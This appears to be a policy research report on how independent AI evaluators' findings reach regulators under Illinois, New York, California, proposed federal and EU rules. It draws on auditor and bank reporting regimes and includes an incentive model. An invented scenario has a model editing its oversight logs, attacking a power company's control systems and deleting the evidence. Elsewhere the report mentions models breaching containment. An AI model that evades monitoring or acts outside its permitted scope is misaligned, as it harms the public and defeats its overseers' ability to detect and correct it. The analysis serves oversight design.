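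The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require every large developer to have an annual compliance audit, in a clause that follows AISMA's almost word for word. The auditor would report to the developer, which would have 30 days to publish a redacted version. The developer would also send that version to the US Attorney General, to any state attorney general who has opted in, and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. Officials who request the report would be entitled to a redacted copy, as in Illinois.

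However, a separate clause requires developers to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version of anything they publish with redactions. That should include the audit report, which developers have to publish. The bill sets no deadline for sending it, and a developer's lawyers might argue that the specific clause on audits overrides the general one on redactions. The US Attorney General and the state attorneys general who have opted in could sue a developer for violations, but the bill does not list them as recipients of the unredacted copy. The Under Secretary could presumably share it with them.

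Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, including for models used only internally. The IVO would send its full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and the developer would then publish a redacted version within 30 days. The IVO would decide how often to report based on the risks, but at least once every six months.

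Simultaneous delivery removes the developer's chance to edit the government's copy. In the logs example, the Under Secretary would read an unredacted account of the fault on the same day as the company's executives. The developer would probably already know about the fault, because its staff would have been answering the IVO's questions for months, and the clause does not forbid the IVO from discussing a draft. But the IVO's lead assessor must sign a certificate that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, which makes it riskier to drop a finding as a favour.

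The government would also learn what the IVO could not examine, because the report must describe any material limits on the IVO's access. The IVO and the developer would have to keep the full report and its supporting material for at least five years. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand to see both, whereas an AISMA auditor may have been unable to keep any evidence.

Because AI can change a lot in six months, the bill also provides for supplemental reports. If an IVO concludes from new information that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send one, again to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The same applies if the IVO decides that its earlier recommendations would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told the government has become misleading. The report must assess whether the problem threatens an imminent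 catastrophe. Such a threat could also trigger a duty to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Under Secretary could also order an assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier result, check whether a developer had made the recommended corrections, or examine a model after a serious incident. Neither AISMA nor the New York bill gives officials a comparable power, so a state official who read a worrying audit would generally have to wait for the next annual one to learn whether anything had changed.

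It is less clear whether state attorneys general would receive full reports. One clause lets them opt in to receive IVO reports, but another has the developer send them the redacted version, and only the two federal officials can demand the unredacted one. A state attorney general who thought a redaction went too far could ask the Under Secretary to review it and would get a decision within 30 days. The public could not use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain IVO reports that the Under Secretary holds.

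If the FRONTIER Act became law, Illinois might receive less information than it would under AISMA. AISMA lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, if the state has designated that law as substantially equivalent and it requires audits at least as strict. If Illinois designated the FRONTIER Act, the state Attorney General could opt in and receive redacted reports from the federal system, but the state's emergency agency would apparently lose its own copy.

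The IVO route would also take time to set up. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have a year from the date the first IVO with room for a client is licensed, and the first report could take up to six months more. Allowing some time for licensing, the Under Secretary might not receive the first full report until two years or more after enactment. Compliance audits could begin within a year.

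### What the EU's AI Office receives

In the European Union, evaluators' findings reach the government through the developer's own report. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A signatory must give a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may redact this report only where national security law requires it.

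The developer must include any available reports from independent outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations permit, or explain why the code's exceptions allowed it to do without them. Contracts for AI evaluations have usually been confidential so far, so the confidentiality limit could exclude a lot. The AI Office would receive nearly all of the developer's own account, but might receive much less of the evaluator's.

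### The routes compared

| Route | Status in December 2026 | Who sends the evaluator's report, and to whom | When | What officials can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: AISMA | Law; audits begin in January 2028 | Developer to the state emergency agency and Attorney General | Within 30 days of receiving the annual report | Redacted version, even on request |
| New York: A11636/S10373 | Bill in committee | Nobody; officials must ask the developer | On request; verifier publishes a summary within 60 days | Full text, by inspection |
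| California: SB 813 | Law; IVO criteria due by January 2028 | Nobody; IVOs report annually on their own methods and independence | No sooner than 12 months after designation | No findings about developers |
| California: AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from January 2029 | Auditor to the audited company only | No deadline | Normally nothing; possibly the report, if the state investigates the auditor |
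| White House Accord | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Auditor to a committee of the company's board | No deadline | Whatever the company chooses to share |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Bill in Congress | Developer to the Under Secretary, US Attorney General and opted-in state attorneys general | Within 30 days of receiving the annual report | Redacted version; the Under Secretary apparently also gets the full text |
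| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Bill in Congress | IVO to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously | At least every six months; within seven days if an earlier finding no longer holds | Full text for the Under Secretary, and for the US Attorney General on request |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code for signatories | Developer to the AI Office, with its own report on the model | By the time the model goes on the market | Evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality obligations allow |

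## When may an evaluator refer a finding to the authorities, and when must it?

The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO refer a developer that obstructed its work, and would require it to refer any model that it judged to fall short of the bill's safety standard in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Illinois gives its auditors no right or duty to refer findings, and it lets developers impose confidentiality terms that might prevent referrals. EU law already allows a panel of independent experts to send the AI Office a formal alert, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. There is no public record of the panel sending an alert.

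### What an IVO may refer

Section 5(p) of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives lets an IVO refer "any violation of this section" to the US Attorney General and to all state attorneys general who have opted in. These attorneys general can sue the developer for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, and ask a court to order the developer to comply.

The permission is narrow because it covers only violations of "this section," meaning section 5, which governs the dealings between very large developers and their IVOs. A developer violates it by, for example, failing to hire an IVO, withholding records, or missing the deadline for responding to the IVO's recommendations. The developer's duty to comply with its own framework is in section 4. The IVO's permission to refer would therefore cover a developer that answered its recommendations three days late,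 but not one that secretly stopped reviewing the logs it had promised to review.

This may be a drafting oversight. It might not matter much in practice, because the IVO could describe the broken promise in its report, which the Under Secretary would receive and the Attorney General could demand to see, though the Attorney General would have to know there was something to look for.

A bigger gap is that weak safeguards do not violate section 5. The section requires a developer to hire somebody to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, but sets no penalty for a bad result. An IVO that found the safeguards inadequate but saw no imminent danger would therefore have nothing to refer, though it could report the weakness and recommend a repair. Many serious findings would probably be of this kind.

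### What an IVO must refer

An IVO must refer a matter to the Secretary of Commerce if it determines, during its work under section 5, that a very large developer's model fails the bill's mitigation standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must do so as soon as practicable, and no later than 72 hours after the determination. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order suspending or restricting the model, but has no deadline for deciding.

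A model meets the standard if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $40 billion in benefits and might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. The bill does not prescribe this arithmetic, but an IVO would have to do something like it, and nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe from a 5% chance. The IVO would also have to put a value on human lives and forecast a product's economic benefits, which is an odd task for specialists in biological weapons or computer security. The standard also allows more risk from more useful models, so the model with the 5% risk would pass if its benefits were $80 billion.

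The IVO must also decide whether the risk is imminent. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is broader than the ordinary meaning of "imminent", because a risk can be present for years without causing any harm. Read literally, the definition covers almost any catastrophic risk from a model that is already running, so an IVO would have to refer nearly every such model that failed the standard. The drafters probably meant something narrower. Elsewhere they require IVOs to assess whether a newly discovered problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be pointless if the answer were almost always yes. The Under Secretary could settle the matter by regulation, but the bill does not require this.

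Even on the broad reading, the duty to refer is narrower than the Secretary's power to act. The Secretary may issue an emergency order after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the model's benefits. An IVO might decide that a model posed such a risk but was useful enough to meet the standard anyway. The IVO would then have no duty to refer the model, even though the Secretary could lawfully suspend it.

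### When the clock starts

The 72 hours start when the IVO itself makes a determination. The bill does not specify how soon after a discovery the IVO must make it, and an IVO could therefore spend a month on internal review without missing the deadline. The bill also does not specify who in the organisation makes the determination or how confident they must be.

Developers get less latitude, because they must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. An investigator could look up when the developer's staff received an email containing those facts, but would find it much harder to prove when the partners of an IVO made up their minds.

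There are sensible reasons to leave this judgement to the IVO. Evaluators often get alarming results that turn out to be caused by faults in the test, and a duty to refer every suspicion could overwhelm the Secretary's office with false alarms. It might also discourage evaluators from writing their suspicions down. But an IVO also has commercial reasons to hesitate, because the developer chooses which IVO to hire and could lose a lot of money if the Secretary suspended its model.

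The bill sets no fine for an IVO that should have referred a model and didn't. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the IVO's licence upon finding that it had failed in its duties under section 5, but would need evidence that the IVO had reached the determination and not reported it.

The rules on subcontracting might help a little. An IVO may subcontract parts of its assessment, for example to a biosecurity laboratory, and the subcontractor takes on all of the IVO's obligations for its share of the work. The laboratory would apparently have its own duty to refer, even if the IVO's partners disagreed with its conclusions.

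### When an earlier finding no longer holds

The separate duty to file a supplemental report within seven days makes it harder for an IVO to put off deciding whether a risk is imminent. This report is not a referral, because it informs the Under Secretary without asking the Secretary to consider an order. But it must address whether the risk is imminent, and the bill forbids an IVO from knowingly misstating or omitting anything material. The IVO therefore has about a week to take a written position. If it writes that the risk is imminent and the model fails the standard, it can hardly deny having made the determination that starts the 72 hours.

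This deadline also starts with a determination, so an IVO could delay it too. But cautious partners would agree much more readily that January's report is out of date than that a catastrophe may be near. A more serious limitation is that the duty doesn't cover an IVO's first assessment of a developer, when there is no earlier finding to revise. Ordinary six-monthly reports must describe any failure to meet the standard but don't have to discuss whether the danger is imminent.

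### The June draft had only the permission

The duty to refer seems to be a late addition. A broader discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also provided for licensed IVOs. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, they could refer violations to the US Attorney General or to state attorneys general who had opted in. The summary mentions neither a duty to refer nor emergency orders, both of which are in the July bill. Without emergency orders, an urgent referral would have had no obvious purpose.

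In other ways the June draft would have made referrals more likely. It required an IVO for every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue, whereas the July bill requires one only for very large developers. It would also have barred AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law. An IVO working for a developer might well have counted as an independent contractor.

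The July bill has no whistleblower section. An assessor who believed her partners were wrongly refusing to make a referral would have to rely on whatever protection other laws gave her.

### From discovery to referral: an invented example

Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in 2027, and in January 2030 an IVO reports that a very large developer's safeguards are acceptable.

On Monday 4 March 2030, an IVO engineer discovers that the developer's newest model can edit the logs that staff use to check on it. No deadline starts, because the IVO has not determined anything yet. The engineer asks for backup copies of the logs, to see whether the model has ever used this ability. The developer must provide timely access under the bill, but it stalls for more than a week. The IVO may refer this violation to the Attorney General. It decides not to, because it needs the staff's cooperation, and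 the backups arrive on Wednesday 13 March.

On Thursday 14 March, the lead assessor concludes that January's favourable finding, which relied on the logs, no longer holds. The IVO has until Thursday 21 March to send its supplemental report.

On the morning of Monday 18 March, the engineer finds entries in the backups that are missing from the live logs. The model has been attacking an electricity company's control systems without supervision and deleting the evidence. The IVO tells the developer at once. The model's behaviour probably counts as a critical safety incident, because the definition includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer therefore has until the morning of Thursday 21 March to report it to the Under Secretary.

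The IVO's partners spend the next day and a half arguing about whether the attacks could cause a blackout that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. At 4 p.m. on Tuesday 19 March, they determine that the risk of such a blackout is real and imminent and outweighs the model's benefits. They must refer the matter to the Secretary by 4 p.m. on Friday 22 March, or sooner if practicable.

If they use all the time allowed, the Secretary receives the referral 18 days after the engineer's discovery, and the IVO has met every deadline. The IVO would still have met the referral deadline if the partners had needed another month to agree. The Under Secretary would have had an earlier warning from the supplemental report due on 21 March, but that report would not have included a request for an emergency order.

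### Can a confidentiality clause stop a referral?

An auditor in Illinois who made the same discovery would have no referral procedure to follow. AISMA, the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly, has the auditor report to the developer, not to the state. The act does not forbid the auditor from calling the Attorney General, but the auditor's contract might.

AISMA allows a developer to impose "confidentiality requirements" on its auditor to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The clause makes no exception for disclosures to the state. A developer could ask its auditor to promise not to tell any third party anything it learned, and on its face that promise would cover the Attorney General.

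The auditor would have some good counterarguments. AISMA permits confidentiality terms only for the purposes it lists, and the mere fact that a developer has broken the law is not a trade secret. A court might also refuse to enforce a contract that concealed a violation or a danger to the public. But the auditor would have to risk referring the finding before knowing how a court would rule, and it might lose the client whatever the ruling.

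AISMA's whistleblower protections might cover the auditor's staff. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill, an earlier text, forbids a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from disclosing certain dangers or violations to the Attorney General. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition does not specify the employer, so it could include someone who works for the auditor.

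However, the same section requires the developer to display notices in its workplaces and run an anonymous reporting process for covered employees, which suggests that legislators had the developer's own staff in mind. The section would protect the individual employee but not the auditing firm. Silencing a covered employee is not on the list of violations that carry civil penalties.

The auditor could also try AISMA's mechanism for the public to report critical safety incidents. Officials must review reports from developers, but they can choose whether to review those from the public. The mechanism also covers only incidents that have already happened. An auditor might use it to report that a model had deceived its developer by deleting log entries, but not that a model was capable of doing so.

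So AISMA probably doesn't give developers a clear power to block a referral, but it leaves enough doubt to deter a cautious auditor. The auditor's best protection would be to insist that the contract include an exception for disclosures to the state. AISMA does not prevent this, but the developer would have to agree.

IVOs would be in a stronger position under the FRONTIER Act. A developer's confidentiality terms would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A private contract could hardly excuse an IVO from a federal duty to refer an imminent catastrophic risk. The permission to refer lesser violations would be more vulnerable, because a developer could argue that the IVO had agreed not to use it. The IVO might avoid that argument by telling the Attorney General only that a violation had occurred and which page of its report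 to read, since the Attorney General would have a right to see the full text.

The bill gives IVOs immunity from most lawsuits over harm from a catastrophe, but the clause doesn't mention referrals. It wouldn't clearly protect an IVO if a developer sued over revenue lost because of a mistaken referral. The bill's compliance auditors would be worse off, because they would have no right to refer and developers could impose much the same confidentiality terms on them as in Illinois.

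### The EU's scientific panel

The EU gives the power to raise an alarm to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026. They serve for two years and must be independent of AI developers. The Commission's list of members includes Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. The panel does not routinely audit developers as an IVO would, and a member who learned of a fault through an evaluator's confidential work might not be free to tell the other members.

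Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. An alert on the second ground could lead to stricter rules for a model that the AI Office had overlooked, even if the model has no fault.

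The panel needs only a reason to suspect, which is a much lower bar than the determination an IVO must make, and it does not have to weigh the model's benefits. But it never has a duty to send an alert, however worried its members are.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), any member may start preparing an alert, but more than half of all members must vote to send it (31 if the panel has its full 60). The panel's rules may allow voting by silence procedure, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. The European Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who draft alerts on their own initiative do so unpaid.

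The panel may also have to work from weaker evidence than an IVO. To get documents from a developer, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, and must then persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. If three members ask, the chair can have a hearing organised to gather evidence, where an outside evaluator could present its findings. But the Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions, so an evaluator with a confidentiality agreement might stay away.

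Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to evaluate it and decide whether to use its powers, which include demanding information from the developer and testing the model. If it decides not to use them, it must close the alert. It can extend the process by asking for more information, because the two weeks don't start until the alert is complete. It must give reasons when it refuses to request documents for the panel, but not when it closes an alert. Still, the panel can force officials to decide by a deadline, which the FRONTIER Act would not let an IVO do.

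The panel had apparently sent no alerts by December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, does not mention one. This is not conclusive, because the rules do not clearly require anyone to announce an alert.

The panel has had some influence without issuing an alert. It held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, and then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, and what the companies had changed as a result. The AI Office doesn't need an alert to use its powers. It had issued its first formal information requests under the AI Act on 29 August, some of which concerned independent external evaluations of models, according to Mondaq's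 *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. While the office is willing to investigate, advising it on what to ask is probably quicker than collecting 31 votes for an alert, which would be more useful if the office were reluctant to act.

Outside evaluators have no equivalent of the qualified alert, but their staff may be able to use the AI Office's whistleblower tool. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the tool accepts anonymous reports from contractors and others with a professional connection to a model's developer, and lets them answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The office's general complaints tool would be of little use to them because it is not anonymous and excludes the main obligations on developers of general-purpose models. Even an anonymous report might not protect an evaluator's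 employee for long, because the developer would have few people to suspect if, for example, only four people outside the company had seen the editable logs.

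## Do professionals with a duty to refer use it?

Professionals with a duty to refer don't use it reliably. In roughly the first seven years after US auditors acquired a duty to escalate their clients' illegal acts, the financial regulator received 29 notices. American banks and other financial businesses, which must report suspicious transactions, sent the government 4.8 million reports in 2025 alone. The auditors probably reported too little and the banks probably report too much, and much of the difference seems to come from what each stands to lose by not reporting. The FRONTIER Act's referral duty is still a proposal, so older regimes like these are the best available guide to how AI evaluators would respond to such a duty.

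### How an auditor's finding reaches the SEC

Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act applies to the auditors of publicly traded companies. Congress added it in 1995, and it took effect for financial years starting in 1996 or later. Auditors must look for illegal acts as well as report them. *Audit requirements*, the official text on govinfo, requires every audit to include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the accounts.

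GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the office that investigates for Congress, describes what an auditor must do after finding wrongdoing. An auditor who discovers, for example, that a company has been recording sales that never took place must tell the appropriate managers as soon as possible and make sure that the board of directors or its audit committee knows. If the managers correct the accounts and deal with whoever was responsible, the matter can end without the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ever hearing of it.

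The auditor has to take further steps only if it concludes that the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, that senior management has not taken timely and proper action, and that this failure will probably force the auditor to resign or depart from its standard audit report. It then reports these conclusions to the board, which has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC.

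The last two steps are very fast, but the earlier ones can take an auditor a long time, and each gives the company another chance to fix the problem or talk the auditor out of it.

### Twenty-nine notices

According to GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), the SEC had received six notices by mid-December 1999. It had received another 23 by 15 May 2003. For comparison, companies filed about 2,800 change-of-auditor forms with the SEC in the 2002 fiscal year alone.

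SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every notice. By May 2003 the SEC had brought actions against eight of the 29 companies and was still investigating ten. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had gone out of business or had fixed the problem to the SEC's satisfaction.

The auditors' professional body explained the low number by saying that managers and boards usually deal with an illegal act once the auditor raises it. If so, Section 10A might be working well, because the threat of a notice would be enough. But the SEC had evidence that auditors sometimes stayed silent. By the end of 1999 it had identified seven more cases where a notice might have been due. It decided that four of them showed no sign of illegal acts that required one, and pursued the other three as enforcement cases. By May 2003 it had brought seven actions against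 auditors for allegedly failing to report. Six were settled, five of them with suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC. The seven actions amount to about one alleged failure for every four notices, counting only the failures that the SEC caught.

The record after 2003 is much thinner. The journalist Francine McKenna (2012) asked GAO in 2011 for an update and learned that it had not looked at the subject since. She then asked the SEC how many notices it had received from 2007 to September 2011, a period that included the financial crisis. The SEC withheld the figures as investigative records, but told her it had searched for actions brought in those years against auditors who failed to report and had found no records of any. That result doesn't suggest vigorous enforcement, but it isn't quite proof that there were no actions, since the SEC still lacked the tracking system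 for these notices that it had been developing in 2003.

An auditor can also resign instead of staying silent or making a referral. In two months of 2011, more than 24 companies based in China told the SEC about auditor resignations, accounting irregularities or both. McKenna notes that some of the departing auditors cited circumstances that could amount to illegal acts under Section 10A, but nobody outside the SEC knows whether they also sent notices. An AI evaluator could similarly resign without making a referral.

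Large audit firms had particular reason to think silence was safe. *The SEC's Enforcement Record against Auditors*, by Kedia, Khan and Roychowdhury, found that from 1996 to 2009 the SEC was significantly less likely to name one of the biggest firms as a defendant, even after accounting for the severity of the violation and the type of client. When the SEC did charge a big firm, it was less likely to impose harsher penalties. The study covers SEC enforcement against auditors in general, so it is only indirect evidence of how the SEC treated breaches of the duty to report.

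### A lower bar in the United Kingdom

British auditors of banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms have a broader duty. Under *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001* (2001), an auditor must report to the regulator if it reasonably believes, for example, that the firm may have broken a rule in a way that could be material to the regulator, or that the firm may cease to be a going concern. The auditor does not have to be certain or wait for the board to respond. Auditors have a separate right to report, in good faith, other information they reasonably believe is relevant to the regulator's work.

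This broad duty did not produce the surge of reports it should have during the banking crisis of 2008, according to *Enhancing the auditor's contribution to prudential regulation* (2010), a discussion paper by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the financial regulator, and the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees auditing. The FSA understood that auditors who found something reportable were persuading the firm to notify the regulator instead of doing so themselves. The law does not accept this as a substitute, and auditing standards require the auditor to report even if the firm has already done so. The two regulators thought the practice, if it was happening, suggested that auditors were putting their clients' confidentiality ahead of the public interest.

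The regulator may still learn of the problem this way, but in the firm's words and without the auditor's opinion of how serious it is. The firm can describe a serious failing as a minor one that it has already fixed.

Usually nobody can count the reports that auditors should have sent but didn't. Charity audits in England and Wales are a partial exception, because some of the things an auditor must report also appear in the audit opinion. In the first six months after the list of reportable matters grew in May 2017, auditors sent the charity regulator only 28 reports, although 114 audit opinions contained something reportable. Some auditors may not have known about the new rule, which would be easier to fix than fear of losing a client.

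Britain has recently started to punish auditors of financial firms for failing to report suspicions to the regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over much of the FSA's work, fined PwC £15 million over its audit of London Capital & Finance, a company that sold mini-bonds to the public. According to the FCA (2024), a senior person at the company behaved aggressively towards the auditors, the company gave them misleading information, and PwC came to suspect fraud but did not tell the FCA. PwC eventually satisfied itself that the 2016 accounts were accurate, but the FCA held that it still should have reported its earlier suspicion. The company collapsed in January 2019, and the government and the industry's compensation scheme have since paid investors more than £170 million.

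This was the first time the FCA had fined an audit firm, more than 20 years after the regulations were made. The day before, the FCA had publicly censured an auditor for the first time, in a separate case under different rules, according to Linklaters' *FCA fines auditor for failing to flag fraud suspicions*.

### Nearly five million suspicious activity reports

American banks face the opposite incentives. Since 1996, they have had to file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A typical report might concern a customer who makes several cash deposits just below $10,000. Banks must automatically report cash transactions above that amount. The rules leave "suspicious" vague, partly so that criminals can't learn exactly what to avoid.

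FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million of these reports, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. The ten largest filers sent about 45% of the previous year's total (FinCEN, *Year in Review for FY 2024*, 2025), an average of more than 200,000 each.

Investigators do use some of these reports. In 2025, about 12% of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened originated in a filing under the bank reporting laws, usually a suspicious activity report. Officials at 464 agencies can search the database, and investigators often use it to add details to cases they already have. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to bank filings that year. But the subjects of the five FBI programmes listed in FinCEN's review appeared in at most about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of the total. The share of reports that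 prove useful is higher, because other agencies use them too and a report may become useful years later. It is still safe to assume that investigators never act on most of them.

A bank that fails to report can face large penalties. In 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on TD Bank and two other businesses. A bank that reports an innocent customer generally pays only for the paperwork. The government now seems to agree that this imbalance has produced too many reports of little value. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed rules that would judge banks more on how well their anti-laundering programmes work than on technical compliance, and in July its director told Congress about efforts to cut low-value reporting, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Director's Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* (2026).

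### The "crying wolf" model

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models mathematically how heavier fines can leave a government knowing less. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction. The government sees only whether the bank reported it, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

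If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't monitor transactions. In a middle range, it monitors them and reports only those that look suspicious. Above that range, it reports everything, because even a transaction that looks innocent carries a small chance of a ruinous fine.

Suppose that 100 of a bank's 10,000 transactions are money laundering, and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. If it reports only suspicious transactions, it files 1,080 reports, of which 90 are correct, or one in 12. If it reports everything, only one report in 100 is correct, so the government catches no more criminals than it would by picking transactions at random. The country would then be better off with no fines at all, because it would save the cost of the monitoring and paperwork.

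This result depends largely on the assumptions that the bank is punished only for missing a real case and that it can't tell the government how suspicious it is. If every report came with a reliable probability that the case was real, officials could start with the highest and ignore the rest.

There is suggestive evidence that this happened in practice. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports by banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, though Takáts cites estimates that the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant. Investigators' priorities also changed a great deal after the attacks of September 2001, which could explain some of the decline.

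Pressure does not always have this effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential Italian data to compare banks before and after inspections with uninspected banks. Inspections led to more reports, particularly when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. An inspector can look at how a bank chooses what to report, whereas a fine for missing one criminal mostly encourages the bank to report more. The Netherlands also seems to have avoided the problem for a time, with fewer and better reports, perhaps because its regulators dealt with banks more cooperatively.

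Takáts suggests lower fines, a period of immunity for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. Every weak report makes the good ones harder to find, and a fee makes the bank take that into account, although charging people for helping the police sounds perverse. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole and keep the incentive.

### A simple model of an evaluator's choice

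The following example applies the same reasoning to an AI evaluator. All its numbers are invented, and the costs are in arbitrary units of money.

An evaluator has a worrying finding that has a probability *p* of being real. If it is real and the evaluator refers it, the authority acts in time with probability *a* and avoids harm *D*. If it is a false alarm, the referral costs society *F*, which covers wasted investigations and perhaps a needless suspension of a useful model. The expected benefit of referring is *paD* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*, so society gains when

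*p* > *F* / (*F* + *aD*).

With *F* = 1, *D* = 99 and *a* = 1, a real problem could do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1%, so a 2% chance of a real problem is well worth referring.

The evaluator has other things to consider. Referring costs it business worth *K*, whether or not the finding is real. Staying silent costs it a penalty *P*, but only if the finding is real and somebody discovers the silence, which happens with probability *q*. If it cares only about money, it refers when *pqP* is greater than *K*, or

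*p* > *K* / (*qP*).

With *K* = 2, *q* = 0.1 and *P* = 50, this threshold is 40%. The evaluator therefore doesn't refer findings that have between a 1% and a 40% chance of being real, though society would want it to refer all of them. This looks like how Section 10A worked in the years when the SEC seldom took action against auditors who stayed silent.

Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the evaluator's threshold to 2%, close to the ideal. At 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and the evaluator starts to refer findings that are almost certainly false alarms. The legislature has to set the penalty at about the right level without knowing most of the other numbers.

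It could also change those other numbers. If the penalty stays at 50 but inspections raise the chance of detection from 10% to 100%, the threshold falls from 40% to 4%. Protecting nine-tenths of the business that the evaluator would lose has the same effect alone. Both seem better than enormous penalties, which might frighten competent people out of the job.

The model leaves out conscience, though many people who test AI for dangerous behaviour took the job because they worry about it. It also assumes that the authorities punish silence only when the finding turns out to be real. The PwC case suggests a stricter approach, where an auditor can be liable for not reporting a suspicion it later drops. Under that rule, an evaluator would have a reason to refer every suspicion it had written down, however unlikely, or to avoid writing suspicions down.

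### How a flood of referrals makes each one less useful

So far we have assumed that the authority always acts in time. Suppose instead that it has only enough engineers to examine 20 referrals a year properly, and can't tell in advance which are serious. If it receives more than 20, it has to choose among them more or less at random.

| Referrals per year | Chance that the authority acts in time on a real problem (*a*) | Probability above which society gains from a referral |
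|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1% |
| 200 | 10% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 50% |

A finding with a 5% chance of being real is worth referring when officials receive 20 referrals a year, but not when they receive 200. But the evaluator's calculation doesn't include *a*. With a penalty of 1,000, the evaluator still refers every finding with more than a 2% chance of being real, because it would face the penalty for staying silent even if officials would probably never have read the referral. The same penalty is slightly too low for an office with few referrals and much too high for an overloaded one. The table understates the problem, because each extra referral also reduces the chance that officials will reach somebody else's.

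Officials may respond by reading referrals less carefully, and evaluators who notice this may write them less carefully. If both happen, the duty will produce many referrals that protect evaluators from penalties but do little for anyone else.

### Few developers, few evaluators and uncertain tests

A bank that reports one of its millions of customers loses at most that customer. An AI evaluator may have only five or six possible clients, and all of them will hear about a referral. *K* could therefore be most of the evaluator's income, so evaluators are more likely than banks to stay silent.

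The small number of developers also limits the number of referrals. If five companies came under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral duty and their IVOs made one referral per company each week, the Secretary of Commerce would receive 260 referrals a year. That is far fewer than the 4.8 million bank reports, but it could still overwhelm an office if specialists needed several weeks to check each one.

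Having few evaluators helps in some ways. Officials would soon learn which IVOs exaggerate and which refer only when they have good evidence. They could also call an IVO's engineers to ask how confident they are, and they would already have its full report on file. This weakens the assumption in Takáts's model that a report conveys only suspicion. The FSA and FRC had a similar idea in 2010 when they proposed more frequent meetings between auditors and supervisors.

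But an evaluator that nobody can replace is hard to punish. The FRONTIER Act's main sanction is revoking an IVO's licence. If only three IVOs exist and revoking one licence would leave two developers without an assessor, the Under Secretary will be tempted to settle for a warning. The large audit firms may have benefited from similar reluctance at the SEC.

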